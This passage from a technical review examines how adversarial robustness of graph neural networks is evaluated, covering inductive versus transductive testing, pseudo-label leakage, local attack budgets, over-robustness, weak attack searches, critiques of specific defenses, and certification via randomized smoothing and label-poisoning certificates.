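The argument fails in the inductive setting because the goal is low expected error on unseen graphs. If a new paper arrives with six citations, two of them fake, the model can't use the stored graph to identify the four genuine ones, because that graph doesn't contain the paper. The model could still restore the original edges between old papers, which might help a little.

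The Munich team lists eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting. Ngo and colleagues, working outside adversarial training, also used it for the evasion tests in their 2026 benchmark. Foth and colleagues avoided the problem when they trained graph transformers on attacks, because their test examples were separate graphs.

### Leakage through pseudo-labels

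No published defense simply stored the graph, but the adversarial training method of Xu and colleagues stored something similar. It used self-training, in which a first model trains on the labeled nodes and then predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for all the other nodes. A new model then trains on both the true labels and the pseudo-labels. In the transductive setting, the other nodes include the test nodes, so the final model trains on predictions for the test nodes that the first model made from the clean graph.

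The Munich team separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training for a GCN on Cora, with PGD changing 10% of the edges during training. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. The team found the same pattern with other architectures, with a smaller training budget and on Citeseer.

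A more flexible network came close to the perfect robustness of the thought experiment. GPRGNN runs an MLP on each node's features to get a matrix $H$, then combines information from different distances with learned weights $\gamma_k$:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H\right)$$

If training sets every weight except $\gamma_0$ to zero, the network ignores all edges and becomes an MLP. Trained on Cora with pseudo-labels and an attack budget equal to 100% of the edges, the network scored 82.0% on the clean graph. Its lowest score across four attacks, each changing as many edges as the graph contains, was 80.6%.

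An MLP trained normally scores only 55.9% on Cora in the comparison described at the start. GPRGNN could do much better while behaving like an MLP because it had learned to match the test nodes' features to their pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels already reflected the information in the clean edges, so the network no longer needed those edges.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

The team then repeated adversarial training in a fully inductive setting. They removed a random 10% of the nodes for testing and added them back only after training. Self-training is harmless here because the pseudo-labels don't cover the test nodes. Before each training update, they used PRBCD to attack the current model with a budget of 20%. They then attacked the finished model directly.

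The table gives percent accuracy on the clean graph and under PRBCD with a 25% budget. The team set budgets relative to the edges of the test nodes, not those of the whole graph.

| Model | Training | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Normal | 72.0 | 38.0 | 82.5 | 38.0 |
| GCN | Self-training | 73.1 | 45.5 | 83.2 | 44.3 |
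| GCN | Both | 72.0 | 43.8 | 83.0 | 44.7 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Normal | 72.9 | 52.6 | 81.7 | 55.4 |
| GPRGNN | Normal | 74.2 | 45.9 | 83.4 | 46.6 |
| GPRGNN | Self-training | 73.7 | 57.6 | 84.6 | 54.9 |
| GPRGNN | Both | 72.6 | 64.3 | 82.5 | 69.0 |

For a GCN, adversarial training added almost nothing to self-training. For GPRGNN, it added 6.7 points on Citeseer and 14.1 on Cora-ML, and the resulting model beat Soft-Median-GDC by a wide margin on both graphs. GPRGNN can learn how much weight to give nodes at each distance, whereas a GCN can adapt very little.

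These are averages over only three splits, and the team trained and tested with the same attack. But a different attack, PGD, gave a similar result. On Citeseer, at a 25% budget, it reduced accuracy to 64.8% for an adversarially trained GPRGNN and to 57.6% for one without adversarial training.

The learned weights suggest that part of the improvement came from using the graph less. After training with PRBCD, GPRGNN relied mainly on the $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ terms. The $\gamma_0$ term is the node's own features, and much of the $\gamma_2$ term is the same information passed to the neighbors and back. A defender might reasonably want to use the graph less if attackers can rewrite whole neighborhoods, but few real attackers can do that.

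### Budgets that rewrite whole neighborhoods

Researchers usually limit a global attack only by its total number of changes. According to the Munich team, a 5% budget on Cora-ML permits 798 changes, while the average paper has 5.68 neighbors. The 798 appears to count each edge twice, once for each of its entries in the adjacency matrix. That would make it about 399 edges, still 70 times the average neighbor count. Most papers in the graph have fewer than three neighbors, so an attacker can replace every edge of many of them. When the team ran PRBCD on a GCN at budgets of 10% and 25%, the attack often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had.

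Their alternative, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), also limits how many edges an attacker can change at each node. In most experiments, the limit was half the node's number of neighbors, rounded down, so an attacker could change two edges at a node with five neighbors and none at a node with one.

LR-BCD searches like PRBCD but uses a different projection, because an exact projection that respects thousands of separate limits would take too much computation. LR-BCD instead sorts the proposed changes by value and accepts each one only if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes.

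Suppose the total budget is three, node B may change two edges, and nodes A, C and D may change one each. The search proposes A–B with a value of 0.9, A–C with 0.8, B–D with 0.7 and C–D with 0.4. In the final selection, LR-BCD accepts A–B, which uses up A's budget, so it rejects A–C. It then accepts B–D and rejects C–D because D has no budget left. PRBCD could have made three changes, including both at A.

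With unlimited local budgets on Cora-ML, LR-BCD did about as much damage as PRBCD, which suggests that its greedy rule does not itself weaken the attack. With local limits and a 25% total budget, LR-BCD reduced a normally trained GCN to 48.5% accuracy, compared with 38.0% under PRBCD. The limits therefore account for about ten points. Even with them, the GCN lost 34 points from its clean accuracy.

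Training GPRGNN with LR-BCD also produced a model that made more use of neighboring nodes than the one trained with PRBCD. This difference is hard to see in the accuracy scores. At the same budget on Cora-ML, the model trained with LR-BCD scored 74.4% under LR-BCD, while the one trained with PRBCD scored 76.7%. A tester who looked only at these scores might prefer the PRBCD-trained model, even though it had learned to disregard more of the graph.

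The team found no general rule for choosing local budgets. Using half the neighbor count is a convention, and the team recommends that experts in each application set the limit.

### Changes that alter a node's true class

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are altered, but it is much harder to say whether a paper with three neighbors in a graph still belongs to the same class after an attacker adds three more. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using synthetic graphs where they could calculate the most likely class of any node.

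They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Any two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, which matches the average numbers of same-class and different-class edges per node in Cora. Each node had 21 features drawn from a normal distribution around its class mean, and a parameter $K$ set the distance between the two means in standard deviations. For each value of $K$, they took ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time.

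The reference was the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class given the features, edges and known labels. Each neighbor shifts the log-odds toward its own class by about $\ln(0.63/0.15) \approx 1.44$. If a node has three neighbors of its own class and one of the other, they contribute a net $2 \times 1.44 = 2.88$ in favor of its class, and with $K = 1$ the features add 0.5 on average. Adding two neighbors of the other class reduces the total to 0.5, and a third brings it to −0.94. The other class is then more likely, so a model that keeps its original prediction gives the added edges too little weight.

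The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose most likely class changed after Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class. With features alone, the Bayes classifier was 59.0% accurate at $K = 0.5$, 68.4% at $K = 1$ and 92.6% at $K = 3$.

| Edges added | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 14.3 |
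| Number of neighbors | 60.0 | 55.4 | 21.9 |
| Number of neighbors + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 51.7 |

The last row shows the budget from the original Nettack experiments. If citation graphs behaved like the synthetic graphs with $K = 1$, an attacker with that budget could change the most likely class of nearly every target. Hou and colleagues' local tests allowed even larger budgets for most nodes, up to twice the number of neighbors.

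Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust when it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. They measured how much of a model's apparent robustness was over-robustness. For example, if a model withstands four changes at a node but the class flips at the third, only the first two count as genuine robustness, and the over-robust share is 50%. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the neighbor count, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack that linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%.

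Under strong attacks, the ranking of models also stayed the same whether or not the evaluation counted over-robustness, while under weak attacks it could change. Gosch and colleagues reduced the GCN's over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of test accuracy, by combining its predictions with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges.

A fraudster with fake connections is still a fraudster, just as a synthetic node still belongs to the class that generated it after an attack changes its most likely class. But if most honest customers have neighborhoods like the one the fraudster has faked, a model given only the changed graph that still flags the fraudster will wrongly flag many of them too. Once an attack has changed a node's most likely class, more robustness therefore reduces accuracy on ordinary nodes.

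Real graphs have no known Bayes classifier, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for similar signs of over-robustness in Cora-ML. Among nodes with one neighbor, the median GCN prediction withstood more than ten added edges to similar nodes of another class. They suspect over-robustness in the most stable quarter of predictions. But the attack was weak, and a better choice of edges might have flipped many of these predictions with far fewer edges.

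### Larger graphs and graphs with low homophily

Most of these results come from small citation graphs. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (2026) criticizes the standard benchmarks for covering a single domain and task, with graphs that have very similar structures and similarly high homophily. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) adds that results on small datasets are highly variable and that a paper's citations may predict its category less well than its text does. They want every benchmark to include well-tuned baselines that use only node features. *GraphLand* (2024) offers 14 graphs from industrial applications, but it is a benchmark for ordinary prediction rather than prediction under attack.

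Computation still limits robustness tests on larger graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, only three of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues tried finished within 120 hours. With five edge changes per node, SGA fooled a GCN on 58.7% of the target nodes, compared with 39.3% for transferred PRBCD and 36.7% for the simple L1D-RND baseline. Adversarial training also helped less on this graph. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, training GPRGNN with LR-BCD raised its accuracy under a 10% LR-BCD attack from 52.3% to 53.5%, but lowered it under PRBCD from 50.3% to 48.4%.

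Heterophilous graphs, in which most edges join nodes of different classes, undermine the assumptions behind many attacks and defenses. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that effective attacks on homophilous graphs always reduce homophily. On heterophilous graphs, effective attacks may raise or lower it, depending on how many neighbors the nodes involved have. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) notes that filters based on feature similarity fail on such graphs, because many genuine edges also join dissimilar nodes.

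The choice of attack matters even more here. With one changed edge per node in Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests on Squirrel, Nettack fooled an undefended GCN on only 1.9% of the target nodes, while PRBCD fooled it on 69.9%. A researcher who ran only Nettack might have concluded that the GCN needed no defense.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero under every attack because it had deleted every edge in the graph. The benchmark attacks only nodes that a model initially classifies correctly, so the rate doesn't show how much clean accuracy GNNGuard lost by deleting the edges. RUNG's low rates on the same graphs should be checked for the same problem, since it also relies on a node's own features when it drops the edges.

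The Chameleon and Squirrel datasets contain duplicate nodes, which may put copies of test nodes in the training set. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) excludes both from its main comparisons for this reason. The Munich team used a version of Squirrel without duplicates. On that version, a 25% PRBCD attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 41.9% to 6.9% and an adversarially trained GPRGNN's from 38.4% to 28.9%, with large variation between runs.

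Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, also used the inductive setting. During training, they favored attacks that increase a chosen range of the adjacency matrix's singular values, because they had observed this change in graphs attacked with PRBCD and LR-BCD. They report that their method is more accurate than earlier adversarial training methods, both on clean graphs and under attack, across seven homophilous and heterophilous datasets.

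Newer datasets don't guarantee a stronger test. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) evaluates the RTA model on four graphs outside the citation domain. It reports accuracies between 56.7% and 84.5% under SGA, higher than all the baselines. But SGA is a transfer attack. The comparison also leaves out clean accuracies, so RTA's lead could come partly from better predictions on the unattacked graphs.

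## Partly adapted attacks and proofs of robustness

Designers of new defenses now sometimes report their own adaptive attacks. But an attack can account for one part of a defense and ignore another. Some patterns in published results suggest that the attack's search was weak, though none proves that the defense fails.

### Signs of a weak search

If accuracy stops falling as the budget grows while the model still relies on its edges, the attack's search may be stuck. Sometimes accuracy even rises, as in the local attacks by Hou and colleagues, where SoftMedian scored 8.0% at a 150% budget and 8.7% at 200%. The difference is tiny, but a larger budget can't raise the true worst-case accuracy. A plateau is less suspicious if the model has stopped using its edges, since its accuracy should then level off near that of the MLP baseline.

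An attack can also run out of edges to add. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) proposes deleting the 20% of edges that score worst on a robustness measure. Its attack on Citeseer links correctly classified test nodes to nodes of other classes, and can produce at most 678 edges, about 14.9% of the number in the graph. A single node in Citeseer has more possible links to other classes than that, so the limit comes from how the attack builds its list of edges. The performance of the GCN trained on the pruned graph changed by at most 0.3 points, but this is a transfer result, because the attack chose its edges on the original graph and the test added the same edges to the pruned one.

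Another bad sign is a transferred or gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based one, as happened with RGCN in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found that a gradient-free search can beat even PRBCD, one of the strongest gradient attacks. EvA starts with random lists of edges to change. It applies each list to the graph, runs the model on the result, and ranks the lists by the model's accuracy. It then swaps parts between the best lists, makes random replacements to add variety, and repeats the process.

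On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, a model scored 77.3% under PRBCD and 72.9% under EvA with a 1% budget. With a 10% budget, the scores were closer, at 62.0% and 60.1%. EvA also lowered the accuracy of Soft-Median-GDC more than PRBCD did, though it needed a budget of at least 20% to push that model below the MLP baseline.

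Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute part of the difference to interactions between edges. If changing edge $a$ alone alters the loss by $\delta_a$ and changing edge $b$ alone alters it by $\delta_b$, then changing both alters it by

$$\delta_a + \delta_b + \delta_{ab}$$

A gradient estimates the first two terms but not $\delta_{ab}$, which can be large enough to reverse the sign of the total. The results of the single-node attacks fit this explanation. PRBCD did better with a budget of one edge, where no interaction is possible, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed to flip 16 nodes and EvA failed to flip two.

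Gradient-free searches can be weak too. The next table gives accuracy on Cora-ML under four versions of the search. The basic version resembles an early genetic attack by Dai and colleagues. Targeted replacements must touch a node that the attack has not yet flipped.

| Version of the search | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| With targeted replacements | 72.5 | 68.8 |
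| Ranking candidates by accuracy | 54.0 | 48.3 |
| Both (EvA) | 53.0 | 42.0 |

At a 10% budget, the basic search would have overstated robustness by at least 34 points. If a crude genetic search does little damage, that is almost no evidence that the model is robust.

Filtered edges that receive no gradient are another reason to doubt a robustness result, as in the earlier example with a cutoff at four connections. If a paper reports a standard gradient attack on a model with a hard cutoff but doesn't mention the cutoff, readers can't tell whether the attack could use the edges beyond it.

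Attack results on defended models vary so much between runs that those from a single random seed can be misleading. Ngo and colleagues averaged 15 runs per result. In their one-edge poisoning tests of GNNGuard on Cora, an attack called GOttack fooled the model on 10.3% of target nodes (standard deviation 6.5), and their simple L1D-RND baseline fooled it on 6.9% (standard deviation 4.4). If the runs were independent and roughly normally distributed, a single run of each would rank the two attacks in the wrong order about a third of the time.

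### RUNG and the edges beyond its threshold

RUNG, the strongest defense in the comparison by Hou and colleagues, gives an edge a weight of zero if its two nodes are at least $\gamma$ apart. Adding a small fraction of such an edge passes no information between the nodes, so a gradient search has almost no gradient to follow. A small gradient may remain because the edge also raises both nodes' neighbor counts, which rescale the distances.

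For a single edge, the missing gradient is mostly correct, since the complete edge would also have a weight of zero. But it can mislead the search when several edges are added together, because RUNG recalculates the distances in each of its ten layers. Suppose the target is at 0, $\gamma$ is 3, and a candidate neighbor is at 4, so its edge has a weight of zero. If the attacker adds other neighbors at 2 and they pull the target to 1.5, the candidate is only 2.5 away. Ignoring the scaling by neighbor counts, its edge now has a weight of 1/5 − 1/6, or about 0.03.

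The appendix on the adaptive attack describes ordinary PGD and does not mention edges with zero weight or any change to $\gamma$ during the search. PGD recomputes its gradient at every step, so it could have found the combination above once the nearer neighbors had moved the target, but the appendix doesn't show whether it did.

Some of the evidence favors RUNG. Hou and colleagues also transferred attacks from every baseline model, and all of these attacks did less damage than the direct attack. In the local tests on Cora-ML, RUNG's accuracy was the same at 150% and 200% budgets, but that accuracy is close to the MLP baseline's, so the plateau is not suspicious in itself.

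The results for different values of $\gamma$ are harder to interpret. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, RUNG kept more than 70% accuracy under global attacks with budgets of 50% and 60%, above the MLP baseline. With $\gamma$ at 3, the value used in the main results, accuracy fell to 65.1% at a 40% budget. Hou and colleagues suggest that node features let RUNG use the graph safely even when the number of edges an attacker changes exceeds half the number in the graph. But a smaller $\gamma$ also gives more node pairs a weight of zero, which could produce the same pattern by making the attack's gradient search less effective.

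A tester could distinguish these explanations by searching for attacks on a copy of RUNG with a larger $\gamma$ and measuring the original's accuracy under them. EvA is another option, since it needs only ordinary runs of the model, and a RUNG layer takes about as much computation as a GCN layer. No attack designed around RUNG's threshold seems to have appeared by December 2026. RUNG's scores are valid upper bounds on its robust accuracy, but nobody has shown how tight they are.

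### RGDM's attack on the augmented graph

RGDM trains a diffusion model to create extra labeled nodes and connect them to the existing graph. A classifier then trains on the enlarged graph. In the strongest version, the classifier is SG-GSR, itself a robust GNN. The generator also learns a mask that selects which edges to trust during training, but the final graph keeps all the original edges.

*RGDM* reports two adaptive versions of Metattack. The first changes edges in the finished graph, including edges to the synthetic nodes. The second also differentiates through the mask. It keeps the mask's yes-or-no decisions when computing predictions, but uses the slope of a smooth function to compute gradients. Both make as many changes as a 25% attack on the original graph. The table gives percent accuracy for SG-GSR alone, then with RGDM.

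| Graph | Standard Metattack | Attack on the finished graph | Attack through the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
| PolBlogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

The attack optimizes through only part of the defense. The mask affects the classifier through the generator's hidden features and the synthetic nodes, so a full gradient would have to pass through the diffusion model too. The paper states that an attacker's knowledge of the diffusion model does not show that the attack differentiates through the whole sampling process. It also says the attacker optimizes Metattack's surrogate, so it is unclear whether the gradients pass through SG-GSR itself.

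The order of events also matters. In a real poisoning attack, the generator would train on the attacker's edges and might learn to create misleading nodes. The standard test also adds the edges before the generator trains, but the attacker chooses them without any knowledge of RGDM. In the attack on the finished graph, the attacker knows more but acts only after the generator has created its nodes. Neither test searches for the edges that would most corrupt the generator.

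RGDM's lead over SG-GSR is larger in both adaptive tests than in the standard one. On Cora, for example, it grows from 1.3 points to 3.0 and 2.4. An attack fitted to RGDM should normally shrink its lead. RGDM may be better at resisting direct attacks, or the new attacks may work better against SG-GSR alone than against the full RGDM system. Differentiating through the mask lowered RGDM's accuracy by about one point on every graph, so accounting for one more part of the defense helped the attacker. SG-GSR alone also lost exactly 0.3 points on all four graphs, although it doesn't contain RGDM's mask, and the paper doesn't explain why.

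The results show that RGDM improves on SG-GSR under these two attacks at this budget. For the first attack, the paper reports ten runs and statistically significant differences on all four graphs, but for the second it gives only averages. It also states that the results are no guarantee against other white-box attacks.

A complete adaptive test would take a lot of computation. Training one part of the generator on PubMed takes 153 minutes on a single graphics card, so a search that retrained it for 1,000 candidate graphs would spend 106 days on that part alone. A faster check would be to run the whole defense on a few dozen graphs poisoned in different ways and keep the lowest accuracy.

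### GPromptShield's borrowed attacks

*GPromptShield* defends a different kind of model, a GNN trained in advance and then frozen. To adapt it to a new task, a designer trains a prompt, a small set of numbers added to the nodes' features. The paper proposes two defenses. MD-PT adds different prompts to nodes that look vulnerable, such as those with few neighbors or with neighbors unlike themselves. IA-PT trains an MLP on the features alone and uses its most confident predictions as extra labels when tuning the prompt.

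Its adaptive tests used the graphs from the collection by Mujkanovic and colleagues that were built against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. The table gives percent accuracy on Cora-ML with ten labels per class and one of the two kinds of pre-training. GPF is an existing prompt method without a defense, and the last four columns name the defense each attack was built to break.

| Method | Metattack, 25% | SVD-GCN | GRAND | GNNGuard | Jaccard-GCN |
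|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPF | 34.1 | 53.6 | 37.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| MD-PT | 67.7 | 44.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| IA-PT | 71.4 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

MD-PT scored about twice as high as GPF under Metattack, but lower than GPF on two of the four borrowed sets. The comparison between columns is rough because the Metattack tests used a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 papers, and the collection uses one with 2,485. IA-PT did well throughout, which makes sense because its labels come from an MLP that doesn't use edges, so changing edges can't corrupt them.

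The paper reports no attack computed against its own prompts. IA-PT's final predictions still come from a GNN that uses the edges, so an attacker could run PGD on the tuned model. Against MD-PT, the attacker would first need to relax the thresholds that decide which nodes receive which prompts. The GNN also trains on clean graphs before it is frozen, so if those graphs contain the test nodes, some of the measured robustness could come from memorization.

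The paper also offers a theorem that a prompt $P$ exists that exactly undoes an attack:

$$f(A', X + P) = f(A, X), \qquad P = NM$$

The matrix $M$ holds the few available prompts, and $N$ assigns them to nodes. The proof treats the GNN as a single linear layer and inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. A matrix with thousands of rows and three or four columns has no inverse, so a handful of prompts can't cancel every attack exactly. Even if such prompts existed, training might not find them. *RGDM* proves a more modest theorem, which bounds the error of a linear model on the generator's hidden features, and states that this guarantee doesn't extend to the final classifier.

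### Certifying a prediction by adding noise

A certificate has to cover the model that makes the predictions and every graph within the budget. Randomized smoothing achieves this by building a new classifier from an existing one. It makes many noisy copies of the graph, runs the original classifier $f$ on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. The share of votes for class $c$ is

$$g_c(A) = \Pr\big[f(\phi(A)) = c\big]$$

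where $\phi$ adds the noise. In the simplest version, it deletes each edge independently with probability $p$. Suppose the attacker adds $r$ edges to the graph $A$ and obtains $A'$. With probability $p^r$, the noise deletes all $r$ of them, and what remains has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the clean graph. The correct class $y$ therefore keeps at least this share of the votes:

$$g_y(A') \ge p^r\, g_y(A)$$

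If the right-hand side is above one half, no choice of $r$ added edges can change the prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so it holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

If a node's correct class gets 95% of the votes when the noise deletes 90% of the edges, it keeps at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% after one added edge. After six it keeps at least 50.5%, and after seven the bound falls to 45.4%, so the certificate covers up to six added edges. At this noise level, however, a node with ten neighbors keeps only one of them in a typical noisy copy. As $p$ approaches 1, the smoothed model stops using the edges and becomes as robust as an MLP, but often as inaccurate too.

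The proof can fail if smoothing deletes too few edges. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses a smoothing baseline that deletes half of the edges. At that rate, even if the vote is unanimous, the winning class's guaranteed share falls to 50% after one added edge, which is not a majority. The baseline may still work well in experiments, but this argument can't certify it against added edges.

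A similar argument covers deletions. If the attacker deletes $r$ edges, then

$$g_y(A') \ge 1 - \frac{1 - g_y(A)}{p^r}$$

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds each missing one with probability 0.001. They checked certificates against three deletions. With $p = 0.4$ and $r = 3$, $p^r$ is 0.064, so the correct class needs more than 96.8% of the votes. The rare additions barely change that threshold. A tester can only estimate the vote share from samples. If 100 noisy copies all agreed, the tester could be 99% confident only that the true share was above 95.5%, which is too low to certify the prediction. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the bound would rise to 99.5%, which is enough.

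The certificate applies to the smoothed model, not to $f$. On the version of Cora-ML with 5,069 edges, this noise would keep about 3,040 real edges and add about 3,080 random ones. The original model, run once on the unaltered input, makes different predictions, and changing a single edge might still flip them. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed model, which needs many runs for each set of predictions.

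An attacker can also reduce the number of certificates without disproving any. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adapted EvA to search for edge changes that push votes below the threshold. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the share of nodes that were both correct and certified fell below the accuracy of the MLP baseline. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only accuracy on labeled data would not notice the attack. The certificates computed on the clean graph remain true, but they cover only three deletions around any one node, and this attack changes far more edges across the graph.

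### Bounding robustness from both sides

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers every change within the budget. Together with an attack, it brackets true robustness $R$:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le R \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose certificates cover 35 of 100 test nodes, and 60 remain correct under the strongest attack on each node. Then 35 nodes are proven safe, 40 are proven unsafe, and 25 are undecided. A better attack could break some of the undecided nodes, and a tighter certificate could cover others. For a global attack, part of the gap may also arise because certificates consider each node separately, while the attacker has to find one graph that breaks many nodes together.

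Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack must refer to the same model and budget. If a tester certifies a smoothed network but attacks the original, certified accuracy could exceed accuracy under attack without contradiction. When the tests match, these bounds can show which of two models is more robust. If one model has 62% certified accuracy and an attack lowers another's accuracy to 60% at the same budget, the first is more robust at that budget, and stronger attacks cannot change the ranking.

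In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, the MLP baseline is the only model with no gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. Edge changes can't affect it, so both are 65.0% on Cora-ML at every budget. Their adaptive attack lowered a GCN to 60.9% at a 20% budget, so the GCN was less robust than the MLP in this test. RUNG scored 71.8% at the same budget, but it has no certificate, so its true robustness could be anywhere below that. At a 40% budget, RUNG's upper bound was 65.1%, so it could beat the MLP by at most 0.1 points.

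This also sets a standard for certificates. A smoothed GNN with 35% certified accuracy would guarantee far less than an MLP with 65%, because the MLP ignores edges and changing them cannot affect its predictions. An operator who needs a guarantee against edge changes would do better to use the MLP unless the GNN's certified accuracy is higher.

### Exact certificates for poisoned labels

An exact certificate gives the true worst case, so it leaves no nodes undecided. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) provides one for attackers who flip some of the training labels. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train, to express the attacker's choice of labels and the resulting training as a single optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. A solver can then solve this problem exactly.

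A simplified case shows why an exact answer is possible. Suppose a two-class prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of training labels, each +1 or −1, and that flipping labels doesn't change the weights. If five labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the total is 1.1. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the worst single flip lowers the total to 0.1 and the worst two flips lower it to −0.7. The prediction is safe against any one flip but not against two. When retraining also changes the weights, this shortcut no longer works, and the solver has to consider both the flipped labels and the new weights.

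*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact certificates for label poisoning to ensembles whose members train on separate parts of the data. In such an ensemble, one flipped label can change at most one vote. If 32 of 50 members vote for one class and 18 for another, six flips leave a majority of at least 26 to 24, while a seventh could produce a tie. This count is not exact, because a flip may not change any vote.

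These results don't close the gap for the defenses discussed here. A certificate against flipped labels covers only attacks that leave the graph unchanged, so it gives no lower bound on accuracy after edge changes. The exact method for GNNs also applies only to sufficiently wide networks.
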